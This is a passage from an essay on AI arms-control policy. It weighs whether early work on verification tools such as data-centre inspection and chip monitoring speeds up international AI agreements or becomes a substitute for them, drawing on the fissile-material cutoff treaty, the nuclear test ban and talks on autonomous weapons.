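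The MIRI draft deals with this by restricting research into better algorithms and letting its technical body propose new thresholds. Neither measure would help before governments adopted the text. Experts preparing for an AI agreement would therefore do better to work on questions whose answers will last longer, such as how inspectors enter a data centre, what they may see, and how quickly governments can change a threshold.

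Delay would also make inspection harder. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread to more places and expect governments to start building secret facilities. Most of the original nuclear powers were not making fissile material for weapons while the cutoff treaty was stalled, so the delay did less damage there than it probably would with AI.

When the talks on autonomous weapons ended, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that these weapons differ from nuclear ones because even individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of them.

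### Does groundwork speed up talks or replace them?

The argument for starting now is that a crisis may leave no time to prepare. Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Scher and colleagues similarly want measures ready for negotiation when leaders decide to act. If they are right about how fast AI may advance, saving even a few months would be valuable. The seismologists' work for the test ban supports this argument to some extent.

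Groundwork might also make leaders more willing to negotiate. A government that believes nobody can verify an agreement has a good reason to refuse one, and a successful trial of verification methods would weaken that reason. The cutoff experience offers little support for this, since Pakistan's main objection was not that inspectors lacked the right equipment. The hope may be more realistic for AI, where verification methods are less developed and their absence could be a larger obstacle to agreement.

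On the other side, Nate Soares of MIRI called the open letter "softpedaling". In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objected that its talk of security measures and oversight makes the danger sound manageable by ordinary methods. Soares was criticising how the letter described the risk, and his own institute's draft also depends on verification tools. But his criticism suggests how groundwork could replace limits. Officials who come to see the problem as a shortage of tools can fund research and feel that they are dealing with it.

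Campaigners say this has already happened with autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained after the review conference that states had agreed only to talk about the weapons for another year while their use continued. Egypt has warned that nuclear-armed states might use discussions of verification to put off disarmament. A government that opposed limits on AI could use research into chip monitoring to delay them in the same way.

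This risk seems greater for AI than it was for the cutoff. The first cutoff group probably did not displace any serious negotiation, and its report remained useful while governments waited. Two or three years of groundwork on AI could use up much of the time available to act on that work. The letter does not guard against this, because it does not say when preparation should end or who would then decide. Ball, one of its signatories, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI down might be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for doing it. Governments could begin discussing the conditions for using the tools while engineers were still building them, without waiting for a finished verification system.
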